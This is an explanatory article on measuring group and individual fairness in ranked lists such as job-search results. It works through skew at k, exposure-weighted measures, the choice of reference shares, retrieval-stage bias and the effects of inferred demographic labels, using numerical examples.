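# Measuring fairness in rankings: skew at k and exposure-based measures

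## How a ranking treats groups, and two ways to measure it

Fairness in ranking is a branch of computer science that studies how ordered lists, such as search results, a recruiter's list of candidates, or a platform's recommended songs or sellers, distribute places and attention among those ranked. Researchers use two main kinds of measure to check whether a list disadvantages a group, such as women or an ethnic minority. Skew at k compares the group's share of the first k places with the share it ought to have, called its reference share. Exposure-based measures weight each place by the attention it attracts, then compare the attention that different groups receive.

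### Lists, scores and relevance

A ranking puts candidates in order, one to a place, usually by a score. *Fairness in Ranking*, a survey by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), gives the example of eight university applicants, each with a school grade average and two marks from the SAT, an American admissions test, all on a scale from 1 to 5. An admissions officer adds up the three numbers, sorts the applicants by the total, which runs from 14 down to 4, and interviews the best four in order. Those four are the top k, meaning the first k places of the list, with k = 4. The right k depends on the case, and may be the number of interviews on offer or the number of results on a page. Instead of a hand-written formula, many systems use a model that learns from past ratings or rankings to predict the score, a technique known as learning to rank.

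The score stands in for relevance, which is how well a candidate suits the person searching. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) uses the standard definition from search-engine research, in which an applicant has a relevance of 0.77 if 77% of the employers who make that search would find her relevant. Systems have to estimate this number, and their errors can hurt one group more than another. The traditional rule for ordering candidates, the Probability Ranking Principle, is to sort them from most to least relevant. This gives the searcher the most useful list by most standard measures, but it doesn't take into account the candidates' interest in being seen.

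A ranking also differs from a series of yes-or-no decisions because moving one candidate up moves another down, so candidates' results depend on each other. Fairness definitions developed for classifiers, which accept or reject each case separately, therefore carry over only imperfectly, as *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes about software that matches applicants to jobs. Ordinary quality scores for search engines do not measure fairness between groups either, since a system can score very well overall while pushing one group of candidates down the list.

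### Why places are unequal

People look at the top of a list far more than at the bottom. Researchers call this position bias, usually defined as a tendency to interact with higher-ranked items regardless of their relevance (*Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, 2026). In *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019) cite an estimate that the first result on Google gets about 30% of all clicks and the first page about 90%. The pattern largely persists when the results appear in reverse order, so people do not click the top result only because it is the best one.

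How fast attention falls down a ranking depends on the page. In *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026) found that several habits well documented for single lists of web results do not hold on streaming services, where viewers swipe through rows of titles. An attention curve that fits Google's results may therefore fit a recruiting tool badly.

In hiring, the order of a list can decide who gets the job. For *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023) worked with the human resources department of a large European company. Its screeners aimed to spend about a minute on each candidate and sometimes went through only part of the pool. They chose which of the software's fields to order the list by, and one option was the candidate's last name. Suppose a screener needs one person and stops at the first who meets the minimum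 requirements. If two candidates would both pass, the one listed first gets the place, and the screener never opens the other's file.

A candidate's exposure is the attention she receives, or can expect to receive, because of her place in the ranking. Singh and Joachims treat exposure as the scarce resource that a ranking allocates, since a job interview, a booking or a readership depends on it. In their example, six people apply for a software engineering job. The three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men above all the women. Singh and Joachims write that the women then get 30% less exposure, but the discount they assume, 1/log(place + 1), leaves the women about 45% below the men. Either way, an average difference of 0.03 in relevance produces a large difference in opportunity.

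### Two ways to lose out

A group can lose out in a ranking when too few of its members reach the top k, or when enough do but they are placed low within it. In *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018) say a fair ranking should avoid both under-representation and systematic relegation to lower positions.

A small example separates the two. An employer searches a recruiting site, and 100 qualified candidates match, 40 of them women and 60 men. The first page shows ten. Here are three first pages that the site might return, with W for a woman and M for a man:

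| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | M | M | W | M | W | M | M | W | M | W |
| List B | M | M | M | M | M | M | W | W | W | W |
| List C | W | M | M | M | M | M | M | W | W | W |

Each list has four women in ten places, which matches the women's 40% share of the pool. All three are fair by that count, and none does the first harm, which is leaving women out. But an employer who opens only the first six profiles sees two women in list A, one in list C and none in list B. List B is a clear case of relegation. List C is harder to judge because one woman has the top place and the other three have the bottom three. Whether her place makes up for theirs depends on how steeply attention falls down the page, which the count doesn't measure.

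Skew at k is a measure based on counting places. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, define it as the logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top k to its desired share, and suggest k = 25 for a search engine that shows 25 results per page. It weights all places in the top k equally and ignores those below.

An auditor can make a count more sensitive to order by repeating it at several depths. A prefix is the first i places of a list, for any i, and a group may have its share of the whole top k but not of the earlier prefixes. In the survey's admissions example, half of the eight applicants are women, but the four with the highest totals are three men and one woman. If the officer swaps the man in fourth place with the woman in fifth, the top four has two of each. But the officer interviews in order, and men still hold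 the first two places. Swapping the applicants in second and third place as well spreads men and women evenly through the prefixes.

The other family of measures is based on exposure. The auditor gives each place a weight equal to the fraction of attention it receives, adds up the weights of the places each group holds, and compares the totals. Whenever the weights fall with rank, the women in list B get less exposure than the women in list A, although both lists have four women. If the employer reads all ten profiles with equal care, every weight is the same and both families lead to the same conclusion about the page.

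The choice between the two measures therefore depends on how the list is used. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) built a fairness monitor with a large European job platform. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, they recommend a plain count when only inclusion matters, for instance when everyone on a shortlist gets an interview and the order has no further influence. When higher places have more influence on the decision, they recommend a measure that gives lower places less weight.

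### Parity with a group's share, or with its merit

Suppose the women in the example receive 40% of the employer's attention. Whether that is fair depends on the standard. One standard is that a group's share of the attention should match its share of the candidates. Since 40 of the 100 candidates are women, 40% is fair, whatever their scores. Another standard is merit, which in these measures means relevance. By this standard, the women would deserve more than 40% if they were on average more relevant than the men, and less if they were less relevant.

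Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, draw the same distinction for individuals. Equality of attention gives everyone the same amount of attention, while equity of attention gives each person an amount proportional to their relevance. They generally prefer equity, but think equality suits cases where one suspects that the ranking is biased and cannot confidently correct it. They think it also suits lists that don't answer a query, such as the candidates in an election on an information website.

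Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust the score. The survey by Zehlike and colleagues describes two opposed positions from earlier work on fairness. The first, "what you see is what you get", holds that measured scores are close to people's real abilities. The second, "we are all equal", holds that differences between groups' scores come from faulty or biased measurement. In 2015 black students averaged 428 on the mathematics part of the SAT and white students 534. Someone who holds the first view reads this gap as a difference in preparation that a ranking may reflect. Someone who holds the second attributes it to unequal schooling or a biased test, and does not want the ranking to reproduce it. Nobody can settle the question from the scores, because ability can be observed only through some test of it.

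If the relevance estimates are biased against a group, a merit-based measure inherits the bias, and a list may score as fair because of it. A share-based measure avoids this error, but if the groups really do differ in relevance, a site that enforces the measure strictly may have to show employers candidates who do not suit them.

### Groups and individuals

Skew at k and the group versions of exposure test group fairness. *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (Yang and Stoyanovich, 2016) describes group fairness as requiring that the people who get a good outcome have the same demographic make-up as the population they come from. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar treatment, whatever their group.

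A list can meet the group requirement and fail the individual one. In list C, the total attention for women may look respectable because it includes first place, even though the women in places 8, 9 and 10 get little. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) describes the same problem in recommendation, where a method can bring groups of providers closer to parity while concentrating exposure on a few providers inside each group. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) reports a similar gap for users, where a recommender can be very fair between groups but much less fair between individuals.

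For hiring, the evidence comes from simulation. Alvarez and colleagues modelled a human screener who works down a list, becomes inconsistent with fatigue, and picks the first candidates who are good enough. The screener met a quota for the protected group (the group that law or policy shields from discrimination), but evaluated similar candidates differently depending on their position in the list.

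No single ranking can be fair to every individual in this sense, because two equally relevant people cannot share a place and one of them gets more attention. Biega and colleagues therefore measure fairness over a series of rankings. If a site reorders people of nearly equal relevance from one search to the next, each can sometimes appear near the top, and over time attention can become proportional to relevance. When that holds for every individual, it also holds for every group, but it can hold for a group without holding for each of its members.

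Singh and Joachims reach a similar result with a probabilistic ranking, a distribution over possible orders from which the site draws one for each user. A candidate's exposure is then the average she can expect over the draws. Their method works on groups, but it also works for individuals if each group has a single member. With larger groups, they point out, exposure can still be uneven within a group. In the job example, after they corrected the balance between men and women, exposure among the men still dropped from one to the next as steeply as before.

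### When the measures appeared

Most of these measures were introduced between 2016 and 2019. Yang and Stoyanovich released their prefix measures in October 2016 and published them in 2017. These measures compare the protected group's share of the top 10, the top 20 and so on with its share of the whole list, and give the earlier cut-offs more weight. In 2018 Singh and Joachims, and independently Biega and colleagues, proposed measures based on attention rather than places. In 2019 Sapiezynski and colleagues compared groups' attention-weighted shares with their shares of the population, using an attention curve that the auditor can adjust to the service. The same year, Geyik and colleagues, who worked at LinkedIn, introduced skew at k and a prefix measure of their own. LinkedIn later used their re-ranking method for all users of its recruiter search. The older measures are still used. *A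 fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) evaluates group fairness with the prefix measures of 2017 and 2019, and He and colleagues use a variant of skew at k alongside group exposure in their monitor for the job platform.

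## Choosing the groups and the reference share

All of these measures compare what a group gets with what it should get. Before computing one, an auditor has to decide which groups to compare, how to determine who belongs to each, and what share each should have. Any of these decisions can reverse the conclusion about whether a ranking is fair.

### Four candidate references

Geyik and colleagues' formula works with a desired share taken from a baseline population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. On a hiring site, the usual options are the group's share of everyone on the platform, its share of the people who match the search, its share of the occupation in the outside labour market, and an equal split.

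In the earlier example, 40 of the employer's 100 matches are women, and four of them are on the first page of ten. Suppose also that women are 60% of the site's members and 30% of the people who do this job nationally.

| Reference | Women's reference share | Women expected in ten places | A page with four women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the platform | 60% | 6 | under-represents women |
| People who match the search | 40% | 4 | is at parity |
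| Outside labour market | 30% | 3 | over-represents women |
| Equal split | 50% | 5 | under-represents women |

Comparing a ranking with the platform share tests whether women and men who join the site are equally visible, whatever work they do. Comparing it with the share among matching people tests how the site orders the candidates an employer asked for. Comparing it with the labour-market share can reveal that the site never attracted the women in an occupation, which data from the site alone cannot show. An equal split is a goal, and setting it requires no data about anyone.

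Labour-market figures for setting the reference share are often missing. Sapiezynski and colleagues cite a ratio of about 9.5 women to one man among American nurses, which would give a search for nurses a reference share of roughly 90% women. But they point out that nobody publishes such a figure for Android developers in Greenville, Alabama, with at least three years' experience.

The same researchers ran into competing references on a dating service. They ran one query 672 times over a week and collected lists of 100 profiles, which contained 4,407 different profiles in all. Black users made up 13% of the different profiles but 16% of the average list, so the service over-represented them relative to the 13%. But Black users get fewer clicks in online dating, and the service might have been showing their profiles more often to compensate. When the researchers instead used the share the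 service displayed as the reference, most individual lists passed, whatever attention curve they assumed.

### What "qualified" stands for

Geyik and colleagues connect two of these references to established definitions of fairness. Equality of opportunity requires that people who deserve a good outcome have the same chance of getting it, whatever their group. For a search, the good outcome is a place among the top results, and the people who deserve it are the qualified candidates. The condition is then that

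P(shown | qualified, woman) = P(shown | qualified, man).

If 40 women and 60 men are qualified and the page has ten places, equal chances mean that one in ten qualified people from each group appears, so the page shows four women and six men. Whatever the numbers, equal chances make women's share of the page equal to their share of the qualified pool. If the system shows only qualified people, unqualified people in every group have the same zero chance of appearing, so the list also meets a stricter condition called equalized odds.

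Demographic parity requires that candidates in every group have the same chance, qualified or not. The matching reference share is the group's share of all candidates. On the site in the example, every search would then have to return six women in ten, whether the employer wanted nurses or welders. Geyik and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The algebra is sound, but the argument depends on how the site identifies qualified people. Geyik and colleagues count everyone who matches the search criteria as qualified, and they describe this mapping as rough. The search compares the recruiter's criteria with what candidates put on their profiles. Suppose 100 women and 100 men in a city could do a job, and the recruiter filters for a certificate that 80 of the men list but only 40 of the women. The search matches 120 people, a third of them women. A page with four women and eight men has the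 same share of women, so women and men who list the certificate have the same 10% chance of appearing. But among everyone who could do the job, a man's chance is 8% and a woman's is 4%.

Matching is also a yes-or-no test, so someone who barely meets the criteria counts the same as someone who far exceeds them. If the women who match are on average stronger candidates than the men who match, this reference share doesn't reflect that. Exposure measures that use merit address this problem, but they rely on the merit scores being accurate.

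LinkedIn chose the matching pool, the candidates who match a search, as the reference for its recruiter search mainly for practical reasons. The rule is easy to explain, and a recruiter who has looked up the gender mix of sales associates in Anchorage, for example, finds the same mix in the top results. These are good reasons for a product, but they don't show that the candidates who match are the qualified ones.

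### A reference taken from the returned list

An outside auditor usually cannot count the people who match a query. On many services she cannot see the query either, because the ranking depends on a personal profile. Sapiezynski and colleagues therefore propose using the average composition of the returned list as the default reference share, since this requires only the results. If a site returns 100 people and 35 are women, women's reference share is 35%, and the auditor tests whether they also get about 35% of the attention. This assumes that the site has already filtered its database down to people who are relevant enough, so that only their order is in question.

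If a group's reference share is its share of the list, a list that contains no women passes the exposure test perfectly, because women's reference share and share of attention are both 0%. A short list also passes, whoever is on it, if the reader gives every entry equal attention, because each group's share of attention then equals its share of the list.

Partial exclusion is harder to notice. Sapiezynski and colleagues mention a recruiting system at Amazon that systematically ranked women below men. Suppose such a system returns 1,000 people, 300 of them women, but places only 10 women in the first 100. An auditor who can see only those 100 sets the reference share at 10%. If the 10 women are spread evenly through the first 100, the ranking passes the audit, although a share equal to that in the full results would put 30 women there.

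With this default, the measure shows how well a ranking represents the site's own selection of people, and Sapiezynski and colleagues say that an auditor must examine that selection first. Their hypothetical examples are a job site that refuses to add female software engineers to its database, and one that has them but leaves them out of searches for "software engineers". If the selection failed this check, they would call the results unfair without computing anything further. They consider the check for direct discrimination in scoring fairly simple. In an earlier audit of résumé sites, Le Chen and colleagues posted two résumés that differed only in gender and found that they ranked next to each other.

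### Bias in the retrieval stage

Large services usually rank candidates in two stages. A fast first stage, called retrieval, picks a small set out of thousands or millions, and a slower, more accurate model ranks that set. If the auditor computes the reference share from the retrieved set, the result won't show any bias from retrieval.

| Stage | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people on the site | 400 | 600 | 40% |
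| Retrieved | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| First page | 2 | 8 | 20% |

The first page is at parity when compared with the retrieved set, but women have half the places they should have when it is compared with the qualified people. A qualified man has a 1 in 75 chance of reaching the page, and a qualified woman has a 1 in 200 chance. Weighting places by attention does not correct the error, because it is in the reference share and affects every measure that uses it.

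Wang and Joachims (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, call the output of such a first stage "irrecoverably unfair". Their example is an online shop that wants small businesses to get equitable exposure. If retrieval underestimates the relevance of small businesses' products, too few relevant ones may remain for any later ranking to be fair. Second-stage methods also typically aim for exposure in proportion to the retrieved set, so they carry the shortfall forward even when enough relevant products remain. In the hiring example, a second stage that aimed for 40% could fill four of ten places from the 20 retrieved women, but only if at least four of them suit the job.

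Wang and Joachims solve this by having the operator decide, before retrieval, how many relevant items from each group the second stage needs on average. The first stage then handles each group separately, taking its highest-scoring items until a cautious estimate of the number of relevant ones reaches the target. This estimate is the lower end of a confidence interval computed from past clicks, corrected for how likely users were to see each item.

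Wang and Joachims tested two cautious retrieval rules on a Microsoft dataset of 30,000 search queries. Pages that nobody had clicked before formed the disadvantaged group. An average query had 14.0 relevant pages in that group and 6.2 in the other, so for a combined target of five relevant pages, equality of opportunity required about 3.5 from the disadvantaged group and 1.5 from the other. Over 50 runs with simulated clicks, only the two cautious rules always retrieved enough relevant pages from both groups. The ordinary estimate from clicks sometimes fell short, mostly for the disadvantaged group. The cautious rules produce a longer candidate set, however. When Wang and Joachims made the scores for the disadvantaged group less accurate, the rules retrieved more of its pages, which left more for the second stage to process.

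The LinkedIn system falls between the two cases in the table. It finds all members who match a search, scores them with one model, passes the best to another, and shows the recruiter the best of those. Geyik and colleagues count men and women among all the matching members, before either model shortens the list. A model that scores women too low would therefore create a gap between the final list and the reference, but bias in the matching itself would not.

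Newer tools combine matching and ranking. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) examines a set-up in which a language model turns each résumé and job posting into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and only the *n* résumés whose embeddings are closest to the posting's go on to the next stage. No written criterion determines who matches, so there is no obvious pool to count for the reference share. The paper instead changes the demographic details of the selected résumés and measures how often they drop out of the top *n*, which it calls exclusion.

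*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) uses a similar method. It compares two versions of one profile that differ by group, keeps all the competing profiles unchanged, and records how far and in which direction the candidate moves. These tests need no reference share, so they are useful when the reference is in doubt. But they detect only how the ranking responds to the details that the tester changed. In the certificate example, changing the name on a profile would make no difference, and women would still be missing from the results.

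Researchers disagree about which stage to correct. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) deals with systems that fetch documents for a language model to answer from. It recommends correcting the second stage because a fairness goal in the first can make retrieval miss more relevant documents, though it acknowledges that no later stage can recover a document that retrieval left out. It also cites a 2019 result by Dwork and Ilvento that components which are each fair to groups can form an unfair system. So for an auditor, checking the two stages separately cannot replace comparing the final list with a reference from before retrieval.

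### An equal split by convention

Some tests set the reference share by design. In *They're All Doctors*, Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, so it can be used for image search. They searched collections of photographs for professions such as "flight attendant". One collection, FairFace, contains only cropped faces, which carry no information about anyone's job. The researchers removed people under 19 and rebalanced the photographs by race and gender, so that each group had an equal share of the pool.

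This test uses an equal split because the pool is evenly divided among the groups and a person's profession can't be inferred from their face, so an unbiased search would return the groups in about equal proportions. The split is not an estimate of who works as a flight attendant. In the first 1,000 results, the original model's MaxSkew, the highest skew at k among the groups, was 0.26 for gender, which means that one gender held roughly 65% of the places instead of 50%. After further training on synthetic pictures of varied people in the same professions, MaxSkew fell to 0.13, or about 57% of the places.

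The convention is harder to defend when the pool is uneven. The method in *Towards FairRAG* (2026) ranks documents towards a fixed target of 0.5 for women's exposure, and when the remaining places are just enough to reach the target, it picks only from the women's group. In a pool of 20 women and 80 men, an equal split of ten places would give each woman a 25% chance of a place and each man about 6%. An organisation can choose an equal split anyway, for instance because it believes the pool itself results from exclusion. But its auditor should then report the pool's composition too, because a reader can't tell from a skew of zero whether the ranker or the target produced the even split.

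### Combined groups and uncertain membership

A list can be fair by gender and by race and still leave out Black women. Suppose half of a pool are women, and half of each gender are Black and the rest white. A first page with five Black men and five white women has the right shares of women and of Black people, but it contains no Black women and no white men. Geyik and colleagues therefore allow groups that combine attributes, such as gender and age range. Three gender values and three age ranges give nine groups. Parity for every combined group also guarantees parity for each attribute separately.

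The reference share for a combined group has to come from a joint count. If women are 40% of a pool and Black people 20%, multiplying the two gives 8% Black women, which is correct only when the attributes are unrelated in that pool. Combined groups also tend to show larger gaps. In the image-search test, the original model's MaxSkew was 0.41 for race alone and 0.66 for race and gender together, so the most favoured combination had nearly twice its reference share. Combined groups are also smaller, and small groups cause problems in the formulas.

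A person's group is not always certain. Sapiezynski and colleagues give each person a probability for each group, which can include a group called "Unknown". Someone whose first name suggests a 60% chance of being a woman adds 0.6 to the women's total and 0.4 to the men's. In the earlier data from résumé sites, the researchers counted people as men if their probability of being a man was above 0.8, counted them as women if it was below 0.2, and left out everyone in between, 8% of the candidates. Using the probabilities directly keeps those people in the measurement. It gives the right totals only if the probabilities are accurate, so that about six in ten people with a 0.6 probability of being a woman are women. The same method works for attributes on a scale, such as the political leaning of a website.

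### Missing and inferred labels

In hiring and lending, law and custom often prevent companies from asking for demographic data, and people may not want to give it. Some companies infer it instead. American lenders and health insurers use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates race from a person's surname and address.

Errors in such labels tend to hide unfairness. Suppose women are 40% of a pool but only 20% of the first page, half their reference share. A tool that labels 90% of women correctly and mistakes 10% of men for women would count 42% women in the pool and 26% on the page. The ratio would rise from 0.50 to 0.62, so the list would look fairer than it is.

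Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, studied what happens when a site uses inferred labels to correct its rankings. They combined the errors of five inference tools with a re-ranking algorithm by Geyik and colleagues, which rearranges a list so that every prefix contains enough people from each group. Three of the tools infer race or ethnicity from names, one infers gender from first names, and one infers both from photographs.

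One set of simulations generated 1,000 people per group with random scores, re-ranked them into lists of 300, and varied the share of correct group labels from 10% to 100%. It covered six populations, with 100 repetitions each. Fairness improved as the labels became more accurate. At low accuracy, some re-ranked lists were less fair than the original lists.

They then used three real rankings, downloaded in January 2021, of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes. The sources gave each person's gender. For race, three paid workers labeled each photograph, and the researchers used the majority label. They re-ranked each list once with these labels, as the best case, and then with the errors of four combinations of tools.

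On the chess list, every combination was much less fair than the best case, and one was worse than the original ranking. That combination used a tool that had labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic. The algorithm counted them towards the Hispanic men's share, so the actual Hispanic men got fewer places than before the correction. Among the founders, another tool mislabelled three high-scoring Black men, so the algorithm moved two low-scoring Black men far up the list to compensate. The equestrian list came closer to the best case on average, but Asian men remained under-represented with every combination except the one whose tool correctly identified six of the seven. The standard measure of ranking quality hardly changed in any of the three cases, so a company that monitored only quality would have missed these problems.

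Ghosh and colleagues concluded that developers should not feed inferred labels into fair-ranking algorithms unless the labels are extremely accurate. The error rates come from tools available by 2021, so they are weak evidence about current tools. The problem is not specific to those tools, though. Errors concentrate in small groups, so a few mistakes can decide a group's result even when a tool is accurate overall.

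Alternatively, the auditor can ask people, and must then choose between self-reported and perceived identity. Ghosh and colleagues mention that Airbnb uses perceived race to look for discrimination by hosts, because hosts react to the race they perceive. The same reasoning applies to recruiters who look at photographs and names. Perceived labels also contain errors. In the dating study, Sapiezynski and colleagues used a commercial face-analysis program, and the gender it assigned differed from the self-reported one for 13% of the profiles it classified as white.

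### Estimating group shares with few labels

A measure needs only each group's share of a list, not each person's group. Measuring is therefore easier than re-ranking, because an auditor who knows how often a tool errs can correct the total. In the example above, the tool labelled 26% of the people on the first page as women. It labels 90% of women correctly and mislabels 10% of men, so the corrected share is (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20, which is the true share. The same correction turns the pool's 42% back into 40%.

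Correcting with general error rates can give the wrong share because error rates differ from one search to another. If the tool recognises only 70% of the women who appear for this job, it counts 22% women on the page, and the correction gives 15% instead of the true 20%.

*Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by running each search twice, once on the real data and once on a separate collection whose group labels are known, such as the profiles of users who volunteered them. The top results of the second run come from the same kind of search, so they show how the tool errs on people like those in the real results. The paper's best estimator, KDEy, uses the probabilities the tool assigns instead of its yes-or-no labels. It finds the mixture of groups that would best explain the probabilities in the real results.

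They tested the method on 6.5 million Wikipedia articles with 97 queries, grouping the articles by location, gender and the period of their topic. For each query, they computed a measure similar to NDKL, which combines the gaps between actual and reference shares at several depths. The reference was each group's share of the articles that human judges marked as relevant. The table gives the average error when they estimated the measure with 10,000 labelled articles.

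| Method | Location | Gender | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the shares found in the labelled articles | 0.188 | 0.305 | 0.213 |
| Count the tool's labels | 0.212 | 0.068 | 0.173 |
| KDEy | 0.132 | 0.037 | 0.129 |

KDEy had the smallest error throughout. A simpler correction did worse than plain counting for the period (0.285). With only two groups per attribute, counting did almost as well as KDEy, and the remaining differences were not statistically reliable. An auditor who has an accurate tool and a two-way split may therefore not need to correct the counts.

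The test has two limits as evidence about hiring. The shortest prefix was 50 articles, and most methods became less accurate as the prefix got shorter, so the error for a page of 10 or 25 people is probably larger. People who volunteer their data may also differ from those who don't, an effect Jaenich and colleagues say they did not model.

When human labels are expensive, the auditor can label only a sample of items. Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, draw a random sample in which items near the top of a ranking have a better chance of selection. Each labelled item counts as one divided by its chance of selection, because it stands in for similar unlabelled items. Suppose the sample includes three women from the first 30 places, whose chances of selection were 50%, 25% and 25%. They count as 2, 4 and 4 women, so the estimate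 is ten women, or a third of the places.

In a simulation with 800 ranking systems, the researchers labelled 10% of the items and estimated each system's exposure for the protected group. The typical error was 0.034 when items near the top were more likely to be selected and 0.042 when every item had the same chance. It rose to 0.141 when they dropped the unlabelled items and measured the rest, because labelled items from further down then moved up into places they never had. Sampling the top more heavily made little difference for the three measures that weight the first 30 places equally, and for two of them the equal-chance sample had the smaller typical error.

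Kırnap and colleagues describe their estimates as unbiased, and the estimated share is right on average. But several of their measures take the absolute or squared distance between that share and the target. If a list is exactly on target, a sampling error in either direction makes the distance larger than zero, so a fair list tends to look slightly unfair, and more so with fewer labels. The method also handles only two groups. Each simulated figure is an average over 50 queries, whereas a 10% sample from a single page of 25 people would contain only two or three people.

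## Computing skew at k

Once an auditor has chosen the groups and their reference shares, skew at k takes one line of arithmetic:

skew at k = ln(group's share of the top k / group's reference share)

Geyik and colleagues give an example in which 32,000 men and 48,000 women are qualified for a search, so men's reference share is 40%. The first 100 results contain 20 men, so the skew for men is ln(20%/40%) = ln 0.5 = −0.69. Women hold 80% of the places against a reference share of 60%, so their skew is ln(80%/60%) = ln 1.33 = +0.29.

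The paper gives a skew of about −0.3 for the men, which is the base-10 logarithm of 0.5, although its formula specifies the natural logarithm. Natural-log scores are about 2.3 times the base-10 scores, so anyone comparing skew from two tools should first check which base each one uses.

### Why the formula uses a logarithm

The logarithm puts a group with half its reference share and a group with double its share equally far from parity, at −0.69 and +0.69. Without it, they would score 0.5 and 2, and parity would be 1, so the second group would look twice as far from parity as the first. Raising e to the power of the skew gives the original ratio, so a skew of −0.36 means that a group has 70% of its reference share.

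The logarithm also makes the number harder to read. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, rate skew as a measure that clearly shows which way a list is skewed but not by how much. The scale is also not fully symmetric, because a group's skew can fall without limit but can't rise above the value it has when the group fills every place. That ceiling is 0.92 for a group with a 40% reference share and 0.11 for a group with 90%.

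Some researchers use the name "skew" for different formulas. Ghosh and colleagues leave out the logarithm, and He and colleagues subtract the reference share instead of dividing by it. The table applies each version to the men in the example.

| Version | Formula | Score for the men | Parity | Score if no men appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geyik and colleagues | ln(share / reference) | −0.69 | 0 | minus infinity |
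| Ghosh and colleagues | share / reference | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| He and colleagues | share − reference | −0.20 | 0 | −0.40 |

The subtracted version always gives a finite number, but it makes small groups hard to monitor. If a group with a 3% reference share has no places on the page, its score is −0.03, the same as for a 40% group that gets 37% of the places. Fabris and colleagues make a similar objection to subtracting selection rates, because the difference between two tiny rates is also tiny, even if one is thousands of times the other.

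### Summarising several groups

Skew at k gives one number per group. To summarise a list, Geyik and colleagues take the lowest, MinSkew, and the highest, MaxSkew. In their example, MinSkew is −0.69, for the men, and MaxSkew is +0.29, for the women. MinSkew is never above zero and MaxSkew is never below it. This is because the groups' shares of the list add up to 100%, as do their reference shares, so one group can be over-represented only if another is under-represented. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) therefore treats a higher MinSkew and a lower MaxSkew as fairer.

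With two groups, MinSkew and MaxSkew describe the page completely. *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group Fairness* (Sakai, Kim and Kang, 2022) points out that with more groups they can leave out a lot. Take four groups with a reference share of 25% each and a page of 20 places. If the groups get 2, 8, 5 and 5 places, MinSkew is −0.92 and MaxSkew is 0.47. If they get 2, 8, 8 and 2, both numbers stay the same, although two groups instead of one are now 3 places short of their reference share.

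MaxSkew can also be misleading on its own when one group is very large. If men are 90% of a pool and fill the whole page, MaxSkew is only 0.11, while MinSkew is minus infinity because the page has no women.

### The order and the cut-off

The three first pages from the earlier example each have four women in ten places, and women's reference share is 40%. Their skew at several cut-offs is:

| k | List A | List B | List C |
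|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minus infinity | minus infinity | +0.92 |
| 3 | −0.18 | minus infinity | −0.18 |
| 5 | 0 | minus infinity | −0.69 |
| 7 | −0.34 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 10 the order makes no difference, and all three lists are at parity. At k = 5 list A is still at parity, list C gives women half their share, and list B has no women. The result for list C depends strongly on the cut-off. Women look heavily favoured at k = 1, badly under-represented at k = 7, and fairly represented at k = 10.

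The same thing happens with real searches. Zehlike, Bonchi and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, collected results from XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. A search for "economist" returned 10% women in the top 10 and 27% in the top 40. A search for "market research analyst" returned 80% women in the top 10 and 57% in the top 40. With a reference share of 40%, women's skew in the economist search is −1.39 at 10 and about −0.4 at 40. In the analyst search it is +0.69 and about +0.4. In both searches, a recruiter who reads only the top 10 sees a much more lopsided list than one who reads the top 40.

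Geyik and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor has to compute skew at several values of k to understand the extent of a bias. If she reports only one of them, she can choose the result she prefers, so it is better to fix k beforehand.

Some cut-offs also make parity, a skew of zero, impossible. If the reference share is 50% and k is 5, the closest a group can get is two or three places, which give skews of −0.22 and +0.18. *Towards More Accountable Search Engines* (2021) warns that a simple count at a cut-off can show a bias that does not exist. When the ideal composition is ambiguous, its method treats the search engine's own solution as correct.

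### Empty groups and small groups

When a group has nobody in the top k, its skew is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. One such list makes an average over thousands of searches minus infinity. Geyik and colleagues note that the calculation may need an adjustment, and *How Fair is Fairness-aware Representative Ranking and Methods for Fair Ranking* (2021) suggests assigning a large value. The result depends heavily on the value chosen, as it does for the women in list B at k = 5.

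| Adjustment | Skew for women |
|---|---|
| Replace a share of 0 with 0.000001 | −12.90 |
| Replace a share of 0 with 0.001 | −5.99 |
| Add one imaginary person, divided according to the reference shares | −1.79 |
| Add one imaginary person to each group | −1.03 |

Suppose 95 searches out of 100 have a skew of −0.10 and the other five have an empty group. The average skew is −0.15 if each empty group is given a skew of −1.03, and −0.74 if each is given −12.90. Adding one person to each group also changes the skew of lists that need no adjustment. List A is exactly at parity at k = 5, but this method gives it a skew of +0.07.

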